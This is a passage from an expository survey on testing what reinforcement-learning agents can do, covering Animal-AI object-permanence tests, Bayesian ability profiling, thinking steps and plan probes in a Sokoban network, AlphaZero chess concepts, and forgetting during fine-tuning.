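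These tests exclude only the rules that somebody thought of. An agent that goes where it last saw the ball, or behind the largest wall if that spot has no wall, would pass all four. To detect such an agent, the tester could put identical walls on both sides and turn out the lights while the ball is in the middle, so that the ball's direction is the only clue to where it went.

### The Animal-AI competition

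*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for such experiments. While HackAtari modifies existing games, this simulator lets testers build each task from simple parts. The agent is a ball that rolls around a small arena and sees it from a first-person view. It earns reward by touching green or yellow spheres, which stand for food. The arena can also contain walls, ramps, boxes to push and red zones that end the episode. The simulator can mimic darkness by sending the agent a black image.

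Some procedures needed a substitute in the simulator. When an animal chooses between two plates of food, the experimenter can stop the trial after the first choice. The simulated agent instead starts on a platform that it can leave but can't climb back onto.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a competition held in 2019. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent, mostly by deep reinforcement learning. They knew which objects the tests would contain and could train on any arrangement of them, but the organisers kept the 900 tests secret. Animal psychologists similarly record only an animal's first experience of a new set-up, since repeated attempts could teach it a sequence of movements that happens to work.

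The organisers compared the entries with a short hand-written program that steers towards food colours and away from danger colours. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in seven of the 12 categories. The last two columns cover only agents whose total score beat the program's.

| Category | Hand-written program | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
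| Going around a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Inferring where food is by ruling out other places | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Predicting where falling or supported food will be | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Choosing the larger quantity | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

Even the best agents were reliable only in the mazes and the introductory tasks. A category's name is also a poor guide to what a pass means. The program scored 41.1% on quantities, but it adds up the food colour on each side of its view, so it may often have turned towards the larger amount without being able to count.

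### Comparisons with children

A test may also be harder than it looks. In one animal experiment, the right move is to ignore a trap that sits on top of a tube, where nothing could fall into it, yet human adults sometimes avoid it. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues therefore gave 40 of the competition's tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 of the competition's agents (*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, 2022). The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children did much better at going around barriers, ruling out hiding places and finding hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools, so the way the simulator presents those tasks may partly explain the agents' failure.

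In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained two newer agents on one of the three variants of every task, then tested them on all three. One used Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, and would have come 25th in the competition. The other used PPO and would have come 61st out of 64, one place below an agent that acted at random. The competition's top two agents also used versions of PPO, but their developers had designed special training arenas for them. The same algorithm can therefore produce agents near the top or the bottom of the ranking.

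To study object permanence, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues trained five agents with each algorithm, on different mixtures of tasks, and compared them with 30 children aged 4 to 7. The researchers also wrote a program that approaches visible food and steers around obstacles but has no memory. The table shows the percentage of tests passed by the best Dreamer-v3 agent and the others. In the grid tests, the food drops into one of several holes in the floor. In the control version, the holes are shallow enough that the food stays visible.

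| Test | Children | Program without memory | Best Dreamer-v3 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, food visible | 71 | 58 | 70 |
| Grid, food hidden | 69 | 4 | 6 |
| Three walls, food visible | 47 | 42 | 1 |
| Three walls, food hidden | 61 | 11 | 0 |
| Rolling food, visible | 71 | 68 | 41 |
| Rolling food, hidden | 68 | 49 | 21 |

The grid tests are good evidence that this agent lacked object permanence, because it did as well as the children until the food was out of sight. The three-wall tests provide almost no evidence either way, because the agent failed them even when it could see the food. A program with no memory passed about half of the rolling tests, so success on those tests alone would not show that an agent keeps track of hidden objects.

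Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence, at least given how the agents were trained. The training lasted at most 10 million steps and sometimes went badly. The best Dreamer-v3 agent had trained on all the basic tests but passed only 18% of them, while the random agents passed 34%. A Dreamer-v3 agent trained on the basic tests alone passed 80%, so the additional training seems to have damaged skills the agent would otherwise have had.

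### Bayesian triangulation

Comparing tests by eye becomes difficult when there are hundreds of them and each needs several skills. Burden and colleagues do it with a statistical model. The tester first labels every test with its demands, such as how far away the food is and how small it is. The next step is to assume a formula that links these demands and the agent's abilities to its chance of success. A simplified version of theirs is

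$$\Pr(\text{success})=\sigma(N-d)\,\sigma(V-s),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the food, $s$ is its smallness, $N$ is the agent's navigation ability and $V$ is its visual ability. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when an ability is well above the demand, close to 0 when it is well below, and ½ when they are equal. An agent with $N=3$ therefore reaches food at distance 3 half the time, if it can see it. The formula multiplies the navigation and vision terms because good eyesight can't make up for an inability to move, or the reverse.

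The figures below are invented. Near food has $d=1$ and far food has $d=5$. Large food has $s=1$ and small food has $s=5$. Agent A has $N=3$ and $V=7$, and agent B has $N=7$ and $V=3$.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Near, large food | 88% | 88% |
| Near, small food | 78% | 12% |
| Far, large food | 12% | 78% |
| Far, small food | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 47% | 47% |

The tester has to infer an agent's abilities from its passes and failures. Suppose an agent gets some near, small food. An agent with A's profile has a 78% chance of doing this and one with B's has a 12% chance, so the pass makes A's profile about 6.5 times more likely relative to B's. If the agent then misses some far, large food, the ratio grows by another factor of 3.9, for a combined factor of about 26. The other two kinds of test don't help, because both profiles predict the same results.

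In practice, a program starts with a wide range of possible abilities, compares them all with every result in this way, and returns an estimate of each ability with a margin of uncertainty. The tester can use these estimates to predict new results. For large food at distance 3, the formula gives agent A a 50% chance and agent B 86%, whereas a prediction based on their average scores would be 47% for both. Unlike standard methods in human psychology, which need results from many subjects, this method can profile a single agent.

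Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents from the competition, using 69 simple tests. Their full formula also includes random error, a preference for turning left or right, and extra difficulty when the food is behind the agent. Two agents with similar scores, 39% and 36%, received very different profiles. The first had a navigation ability of 1.65 out of 5.3 and a visual ability of 0.31 out of 1.9, while the second had 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision. The uncertainties were large, at 0.90 for the first agent's navigation and 0.51 for the second's vision, so 69 tests were hardly enough to tell such agents apart. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tests, the profiles did predict results on unseen tests better than average scores did.

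Nobody knows the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers also invented 30 agents for a larger set of 2,188 tests, many of them about object permanence. One team decided how likely each invented agent was to pass each test, and a second team inferred the agents' abilities from the results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at finding a single weakness, such as in an agent that had object permanence but usually failed tests with a ramp.

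### Demands that nobody labelled

The second team missed both agents that the first had called "fraudsters". These agents had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. That rule fails only in some of the lights-out tests, and just 36 of the 2,188 tests required object permanence in this way. One fraudster passed 99% of the tests, and the model estimated its object permanence as nearly the highest possible, with little uncertainty. The battery included the tests that expose the rule, but the model gave them no extra weight.

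Another invented agent could find hidden rewards only in the three-wall tests, which were the only object-permanence tests without raised platforms. The second team had not labelled the tests by type, so it wrongly concluded that the agent struggled with platforms. Yet the model predicted this agent's results on unseen tests almost perfectly, with an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.25 for a prediction based on the average score. Good predictions on tests of the same kind therefore don't show that the profile is right. A three-wall test with a platform added would have shown the mistake.

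Burden and colleagues reply that testers should build the model in stages, and that estimates which remain very uncertain mean there are too few tests or the model lacks an important ability or preference. This advice is sensible, but it would not have caught the fraudsters, because the model's estimates for them had little uncertainty. The estimates were more accurate when the labels covered the features that affected behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 whose behaviour depended only on labelled features.

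A tester can also look at how an agent passes or fails. *Animal-AI* records the agent's position at every step, which would show a cheating agent in a lights-out test heading for the middle of the arena first. *Position* (2026) argues more generally for tests that examine an agent's actions and strategy as well as its results.

### What the tester needs to know about training

Burden and colleagues knew nothing about how the 68 competition agents worked or how their developers had trained them. They needed only the test results and a good description of each test. This gives their method a considerable advantage over the CoinRun experiments, in which researchers chose what to change because they knew where the coin had always been during training.

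It can also lead to wrong conclusions. In the competition's tests of support and gravity, the average agent did worse than the hand-written program. When Crosby and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that many didn't recognise food in the top half of their view, presumably because in training it had nearly always been on the ground. From the scores alone, a tester might infer that the agents couldn't predict how objects fall.

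An agent's preferences can also make its test results misleading. One category tests whether an agent will pass up food now for more food later. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms discount later rewards, for example by 1% per step of delay. To an agent trained this way, food worth 2 points that arrives after 100 steps is worth only 0.73 points now, so it should take 1 point immediately. That choice would show what the agent was trained to prefer, not whether it can wait.

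Beyret and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. An experimenter can normally assume that an animal can move around, can recognise shapes and wants food, but cannot safely assume any of this about an artificial agent. The team therefore gave developers an arena in which agents could learn the basic skills. Later batteries added thousands of control tests. Controls work best when they match the main test in everything except the skill in question. For example, a control with food on the ground would not reveal that an agent overlooks food higher up.

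An agent trained for something else may be unable to take the tests. The maze agent sees the whole maze from above, so walls never hide the cheese. A tester could cover part of the image, but the agent might then fail only because the view was unfamiliar. *Just aware enough* (2026) recommends adapting the details of a task to each system while testing the same ability, as psychologists do for different species, but notes that researchers still disagree about whether the adapted versions measure the same ability. Tests from animal psychology have since been extended to systems that can answer questions. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on tasks based on published rodent experiments, with no task-specific instructions and only a numerical reward as feedback.

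Finally, the tester has to know whether the agent has already seen the tests. The organisers published all 900 after the competition, so a developer can now train on them. An agent that passes the lights-out tests after thousands of attempts at the same arenas may have memorised where to go, and its results would look the same as those of an agent that had worked out the route.

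## Giving the agent extra time and reading its internal activity

An agent that works out a route may need more time before it acts than one that has memorised it. Some agents do better if a tester lets them compute for longer before acting, even though their weights and goal stay the same. Researchers have studied this most closely in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

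### A network with internal steps

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times. If $s_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous move and $i_t$ is the processed picture of the board, the new memory is

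$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t).$$

The function $f$ uses the same weights at each update. It mostly combines information from neighbouring squares, so details of a distant obstacle can take several updates to reach a box. The network has no built-in rules of Sokoban and no separate search program.

To give the agent more time, a tester shows it the opening position several times and ignores the moves it chooses. The board stays the same while the network keeps updating its memory. Each "thinking step" adds three updates, so five steps add 15. The tester needs to know only that the network carries its memory from one step to the next, since a network without memory would compute the same answer every time.

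Guez and colleagues gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps on medium-difficulty levels, chosen because a weaker network had failed each one ten times. The agents' success rate rose by about 5 percentage points. A simpler network that had memory but not the board-shaped layout did not improve.

### Which levels gained

For *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and tested it on 50,000 medium-difficulty levels. It solved 76.6% of them by default and 81.3% with six extra thinking steps, the best result among the step counts they tried. The agent solved 6.87% of the levels only with the extra time and 2.23% only without it, so the overall gain is net of losses on some levels.

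At least one of the two settings therefore worked on 83.5% of the levels. A tester who can reset a level and try again may count all of these as solvable by the agent. Someone who gets only one attempt at each level can't choose the setting afterwards, so the figure for them is 81.3%.

Levels with long solutions needed the most thinking. On levels that the agent solved only after six thinking steps, it took longer to place the first three boxes than it did without the extra steps, but placed the last one sooner. In one example, the agent without thinking steps started with a convenient box and left another with no way to reach its target. After thinking, it began with a different box and solved the level.

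Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested another copy on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, giving it zero to five thinking steps. It solved more levels with extra time. The effect was far larger on 200 levels they made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In each, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor.

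By default, the agent solved none of the 200 levels, although it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. With thinking steps, it solved the vast majority of the 200. A tester who ran only the default setting would have concluded that the agent couldn't avoid this trap.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that the benefit was already strong after 70 million of 2 billion training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

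### Why the agent doesn't wait by itself

The agent has little incentive to wait on ordinary levels. In Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' version, each move subtracts 0.1 points, each box on a target earns 1, and finishing earns 10, so six pauses would lose 0.6 points. The trained agent already solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, and solving one it would have failed is worth at most 26 points (10 for finishing, 4 for the boxes and 12 for up to 120 moves saved). Even if pausing solved all the remaining levels, the average gain would be less than 0.2 points, unless better plans also saved several moves. The agent's default play is therefore a compromise between speed and success, while the tester may care only about success.

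The agent sometimes makes extra time for itself. It often walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves. Giving it six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made exactly the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. It had apparently learned in training to pace while its plan developed. This may explain the shrinking benefit on medium levels, since a tester's pauses help less when the agent already pauses where it needs to.

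### Planning time as a setting

In other agents, planning time is an explicit setting. Thinker, which Chung, Anokhin and Krueger introduced in 2023, learns a model of its environment and how to search with it. Before each real move, it tries imagined moves in the model and receives their predicted results. A tester can change the number of imagined moves without changing the weights, though an agent that learned to plan with a few may not make good use of many. The chess program AlphaZero also searches before it moves, but its developers wrote the search procedure.

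A single score at default settings can understate what such agents can do because it covers only one amount of computation. Reporting the success rate and cost for several amounts would be more informative. More time isn't always better. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found one Sokoban level that their agent solved with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and another that it solved only with 128.

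When a separate program does the extra computation, the score reflects both the program and the network. Guez and colleagues' nine-layer network solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. A search program guided by a much smaller network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

Sometimes the network's output layers, rather than its planning time, limit what the agent can do. The Sokoban network's final layers accept only boards of one size. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced them with a simple readout trained to reproduce the original network's moves, which let the memory layers run on boards of any size. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were both taller and wider than any in its training. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on those 16 by 16 or larger, however much extra time it had.

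### Reading a plan with a probe

Giving the agent extra time shows that it does some useful computation before it moves, but not what that computation is. Researchers can look for that computation with a probe, which, unlike the world-model theorems, requires access to the network's internal activity.

Bush and colleagues suspected that the network stores a planned direction for each box on each square. They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled every square at every step with what happened next. The label was the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off that square, or "never" if it pushed none. For each of the five labels $k$, the probe learned a list of 32 weights $w_k$ and computed the score

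$$\ell_k=w_k^{\top}g,$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one memory layer holds for the square. The highest score is the probe's answer. Training changed only the probe's 160 weights and left the agent alone.

They then tested the probe on 1,000 new episodes and measured its F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most squares with a given label and is usually right when it gives that label. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because roughly nine squares in ten have the label "never". The results below are for the middle layer, averaged over the five labels.

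| What the probe receives | One square | Nine neighbouring squares |
|---|---|---|
| The visible board | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| The network's memory | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The researchers drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Over five thinking steps (15 updates in total), the arrows predicted the agent's later actions more accurately, which fits the idea that the agent uses the time to improve a plan.

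A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information, because the right label can be hard to guess in advance. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead, using an entire memory layer. These had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board. A tester who tried only these probes might have concluded that the network had no plan, when it actually stored the plan by location instead of by time.

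A successful probe can also mislead, because it may compute the answer itself from raw information in the network. Comparing it with a probe trained on the visible board helps but isn't enough. Even an untrained network with random weights mixes information from many squares, so a probe might do better on that network's memory than on a single visible square. It would be fairer to train the same probe on the untrained network. Bush and colleagues did something close to this by training new probes at many points early in the agent's training, and the probes' scores rose as the agent learned.

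*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) further reduces the worry that a probe learned the pattern by itself, because it describes reading the plans directly from individual channels of the same kind of network, without training a probe. A channel is one of the 32 numbers stored for every square.

### Editing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses the stored directions, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added the probe's weights for a label to the memory at the matching square:

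$$g'=g+w_k.$$

In one set of 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. The researchers added "never" to every square of the short route and added a direction to the first square of the long one. In a second set, they did the same with two routes for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

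| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits serve as a comparison, because any disturbance along the short path might drive the agent away from it. They worked in about 30% of cases in most columns, and their success varied widely from one set of weights to another. Edits using the probe's weights had a much larger effect, which is good evidence that the agent acts on these signals.

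These edits made the agent take a worse route, so they show control over its behaviour rather than a hidden skill. Bush and colleagues also edited the memory in the corridor levels, which the agent never solved by default. Adding a plan to step into the corridor, or to push the first box aside, let it solve levels without any thinking steps. Alone, this would be doubtful evidence of capability, because the researchers had supplied the crucial part of the solution. But the agent also solved most of these levels without a hint when it had more time.

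The layer where a probe reads a plan most accurately isn't always the best layer to edit. The probe for box movements was most accurate in the second layer, but in the corridor levels, editing the planned box movements in that layer worked no better than making random edits. The same edits worked much better in the third layer. The second layer may hold a copy of the plan that later computation can override.

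A failed edit doesn't prove that the agent doesn't use a signal either. If the edit is too weak, other activity may override it, and if it is too strong, it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play. For two other networks, Bush and colleagues had to multiply the probe's weights by four.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. Its search uses these to choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network without the search. They trained probes for concepts such as whether a player is in check, how safe a king is and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They took some of the concept definitions from Stockfish, a conventional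 chess program.

The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of the network's training, so their results include the raw position and an untrained network as comparisons. Many concepts were hard to read from either but became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, so training had made the information easier to extract.

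McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the pieces on the board. The piece values they obtained settled near those in chess books after 128,000 training steps. Concepts such as king safety and mobility began to matter later than material count did.

A probe's errors can come from how a concept is defined rather than from a gap in the agent's knowledge. One probe was trained to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 extreme errors that favoured White, Black's queen could be captured. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures because its search may stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Stockfish searches further in these situations, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for them.

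### Concepts taught to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts can't find an idea that no human has named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. For each chosen position, they compared the line of play that its search preferred with an inferior line. They then looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

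$$v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ge v^{\top}z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ its activity along the other. Such a vector marks something that AlphaZero's preferred plan contains more of.

Many of these vectors applied to only one position or matched familiar ideas. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns of activity from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

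Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players raised their combined score from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The improvement suggests that AlphaZero's network contains ideas that even the best players can learn from, but it doesn't show that they learned these particular concepts. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, studying the solutions may just have taught the players to look for strange moves. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped separate the two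 explanations. The researchers did make this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from positions that matched it than from random ones.

### Information that an agent doesn't use

AlphaZero's network also contains information that seems to have little effect on its play. One of Stockfish's concepts, imbalance, scores the combination of pieces each side has. McGrath and colleagues could read imbalance from the early layers but not from the last layer before the network's outputs, and it added almost nothing to predictions of the network's evaluation. A tester who probed only an early layer might have expected AlphaZero to weigh imbalance when judging a position.

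A robot's network might encode the weight of a cup without using it to adjust the robot's grip. A probe could then read the weight accurately even if the robot dropped every heavy cup.

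## Fine-tuning on new tasks

A little further training on heavy cups might teach that robot to adjust its grip to a weight that its network already encodes. But fine-tuning can also teach an entirely new skill, so the tester has to work out how much of the final performance comes from capabilities the robot had before fine-tuning.

### Hide-and-seek agents

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) proposed fine-tuning as a general way to measure what game-playing agents have learned. They trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or for keeping the hiders in view, but they learned to use the objects around them. Hiders built shelters out of boxes, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders then locked the ramps out of reach.

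The reward was a poor measure of this progress because a team's score also depends on its opponents. If both teams improve equally, neither score changes. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. For comparison, they also trained a network from scratch on each task and fine-tuned another that they had earlier rewarded for reaching rarely visited states.

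| Test | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move out of sight to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agent |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
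| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly |

Pretraining therefore helped on three of the five tests, and only modestly. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agent's skills were "entangled" with the game in which it had learned them. They attribute the gains to reusing features, such as a useful way of representing objects, and suggest that gains on the other two tests would have required reusing whole skills.

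The shelter test supports this, because the hiders already built shelters in their own game, yet a network trained from scratch learned the new task slightly faster. The procedure may also have slowed the hiders' learning. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random weights, which removed the learned connection between its internal features and its actions. The agent had to relearn how to turn what it knew into movement. A tester who had seen only this result might have concluded that the agent couldn't build a shelter.

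Object Counting worked more like a probe. The researchers froze the agent's weights and trained only a small classifier on its memory, then did the same with an untrained network. A copy of the agent saved early in training, when agents only ran and chased, did much better than any later copy. On the two construction tests, that early copy did about as well as copies that had learned to use boxes and ramps, so these tests evidently measured little of the agents' skill with tools. Scores improved with further training only on the tests of memory and navigation. In Lock and Return, the final copy did 20% better than the first.

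### A general agent for physics puzzles

Baker and colleagues expected more varied training to produce skills that transfer better. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried this with a simulator of two-dimensional worlds made of circles, polygons, motors and thrusters. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. The agent also earns a small reward for bringing green and blue closer together.

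A program generated random levels, many of which were trivial or impossible. To avoid wasting time on these, the researchers selected levels by the score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's current success rate on the level. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. After five billion steps of this training, the researchers tested the agent on 74 levels that people had designed. Without further training, it solved most of the small levels but had much more trouble with the large ones.

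They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the agent on each of the large levels and compared it with a fresh network. Fine-tuning usually worked better. On two difficult levels, one with a hopping figure and one with a walking figure, the fine-tuned copies learned to succeed, while fresh networks couldn't do so consistently. The general agent could not solve either level before fine-tuning. But on a level with a thruster and large obstacles, the fine-tuned copy learned more slowly than the fresh network.

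In Car-Ramp, a car has to jump a gap to reach a target. It must first drive away from the target to gain speed, which lowers its reward. Networks trained from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never been trained on this level, reached the target about 5% of the time at first and reliably after brief fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning here mostly made an existing behaviour more frequent. Li and Liu distinguish behaviours in the "tail", which are rare but appear with enough sampling, from those behind a "barrier", which require several unlikely steps in a row. For the general agent, the jump was in the tail. A tester could still have missed it, since at a 5% success rate there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts all fail. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to 0.6%.

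The fresh networks failed because the reward for approaching the target drew them towards the gap, so they never had a successful jump to learn from. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the jump takes over a billion steps to learn. The general agent had also practised on random levels for five billion steps, and the researchers tested only one such agent on Car-Ramp. Matthews and colleagues stress that only 2 of the 74 levels were solved by fine-tuning but not by training from scratch.

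### How fine-tuning erases skills

When fine-tuning fails, the agent may have lost a skill it had at the start. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes a robot arm that can pick up an object but can't open a drawer. Its new task is to do both, starting with the drawer. At first it never gets the drawer open, so it trains only on that step. The same weights control both skills, and the updates that improve one damage the other, so by the time the arm can open the drawer, it has forgotten how to pick up the object.

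Wołczyk and colleagues call this a state coverage gap, because the agent's earlier training covered the later part of the task but not the beginning. They also describe an imperfect cloning gap, in which the agent starts out fairly good at the whole task, often because it learned by imitating an expert, but small mistakes add up and it rarely reaches the later part. Fine-tuning then corrects its behaviour near the start and damages it further on.

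An experiment with a simulated arm demonstrated the coverage gap. The arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. With plain fine-tuning, it performed almost identically to a network trained from scratch. The best remedy raised the success rate for the full sequence to 80%, which corresponds to about 95% per stage if the stages are equally hard and independent.

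This is strong evidence that a failed comparison can mislead, because the researchers knew the policy had half the required skills. A tester without that knowledge would have seen no advantage from pretraining and might have concluded that the policy had learned nothing useful. The policy also lost its skills quickly. In a test of the final stage, its success rate fell to zero within 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, even though it still gave high probability to some correct actions. When it later relearned the stage, it found a different solution.

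The cloning gap appeared in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. The policy was pretrained to imitate 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Plain fine-tuning made the policy worse, and it did not recover. When the researchers protected its existing skills during fine-tuning, it scored over 10,000.

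The policy also learned during fine-tuning, so that final score doesn't mean it had a hidden 10,000-point ability from the start. Because the policy came from imitation, its initial skills may differ from those an agent finds through reward. Forgetting can also occur without imitation. In another experiment, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on the later rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and then made it start from the first room. The agent got much worse at a later room before it had learned to reach that room.

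### Protecting the old skills

Most of the remedies add a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$. Wołczyk and colleagues got the best results on the robot task with behavioural cloning, which uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\mathcal{B}$ is a collection of states from the earlier training. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current policy's action probabilities are from the pretrained policy's. Suppose the pretrained policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the current policy does the same, the penalty is 0. If it gives each direction probability 0.5, the penalty is about 0.37, and if it swaps the two probabilities, the penalty is about 1.76.

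Kickstarting uses the same formula but takes the states from the agent's current attempts. It did best in NetHack, where the policy was decent from the start. It failed on the robot task because the agent's early attempts consisted of hammering and pushing, and the penalty kept it close to a policy that could do neither. Kickstarting did little to preserve the agent's skill at NetHack's optional Sokoban puzzles, which lie deeper in the dungeon than the agent reached at first, whereas behavioural cloning kept training on them from stored play.

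Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to individual weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i^*-\theta_i)^2.$$

$F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ is to the old behaviour, and $\theta_i^*$ is the weight's original value. This method needs no stored states during fine-tuning, but worked less well. The fourth method, episodic memory, mixes old experience into the new training data. It did well on the robot task but works only with algorithms that learn from stored experience.

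Behavioural cloning can limit forgetting during fine-tuning, but it requires states from the original training or a good guess about where the policy was competent. Protecting a bad policy can also prevent it from improving. In a simulator, the tester can check for forgetting by starting some episodes at a later stage of the task. Wołczyk and colleagues did this in NetHack, running 200 episodes from the points where the AutoAscend bot had first entered a given level. If success at the later stage falls while the agent is still learning the earlier one, a final failure is weak evidence that the original policy lacked the skill.

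The amount of forgetting also depends on how the tester fine-tunes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved the earlier skills of language models and robot policies much better than supervised training on examples did, even when both learned the new task equally well. Forgetting depended on how far the policy's behaviour on the new task had moved from the original, which a tester can measure. These findings are consistent with the robot-arm results, because a policy that forgets less under reinforcement learning can still lose a skill it needs later in the task. Where a policy accepts latent prompts, a tester can avoid forgetting by keeping the weights fixed and searching over prompts, which gave Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, gains of 10–40%.

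### Robot controllers

Fine-tuning results for robots also depend heavily on the method. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid robot in one simulator and fine-tuned them in another with different contact physics. The initial training covered walking speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and some of the new tasks required up to 1.5.

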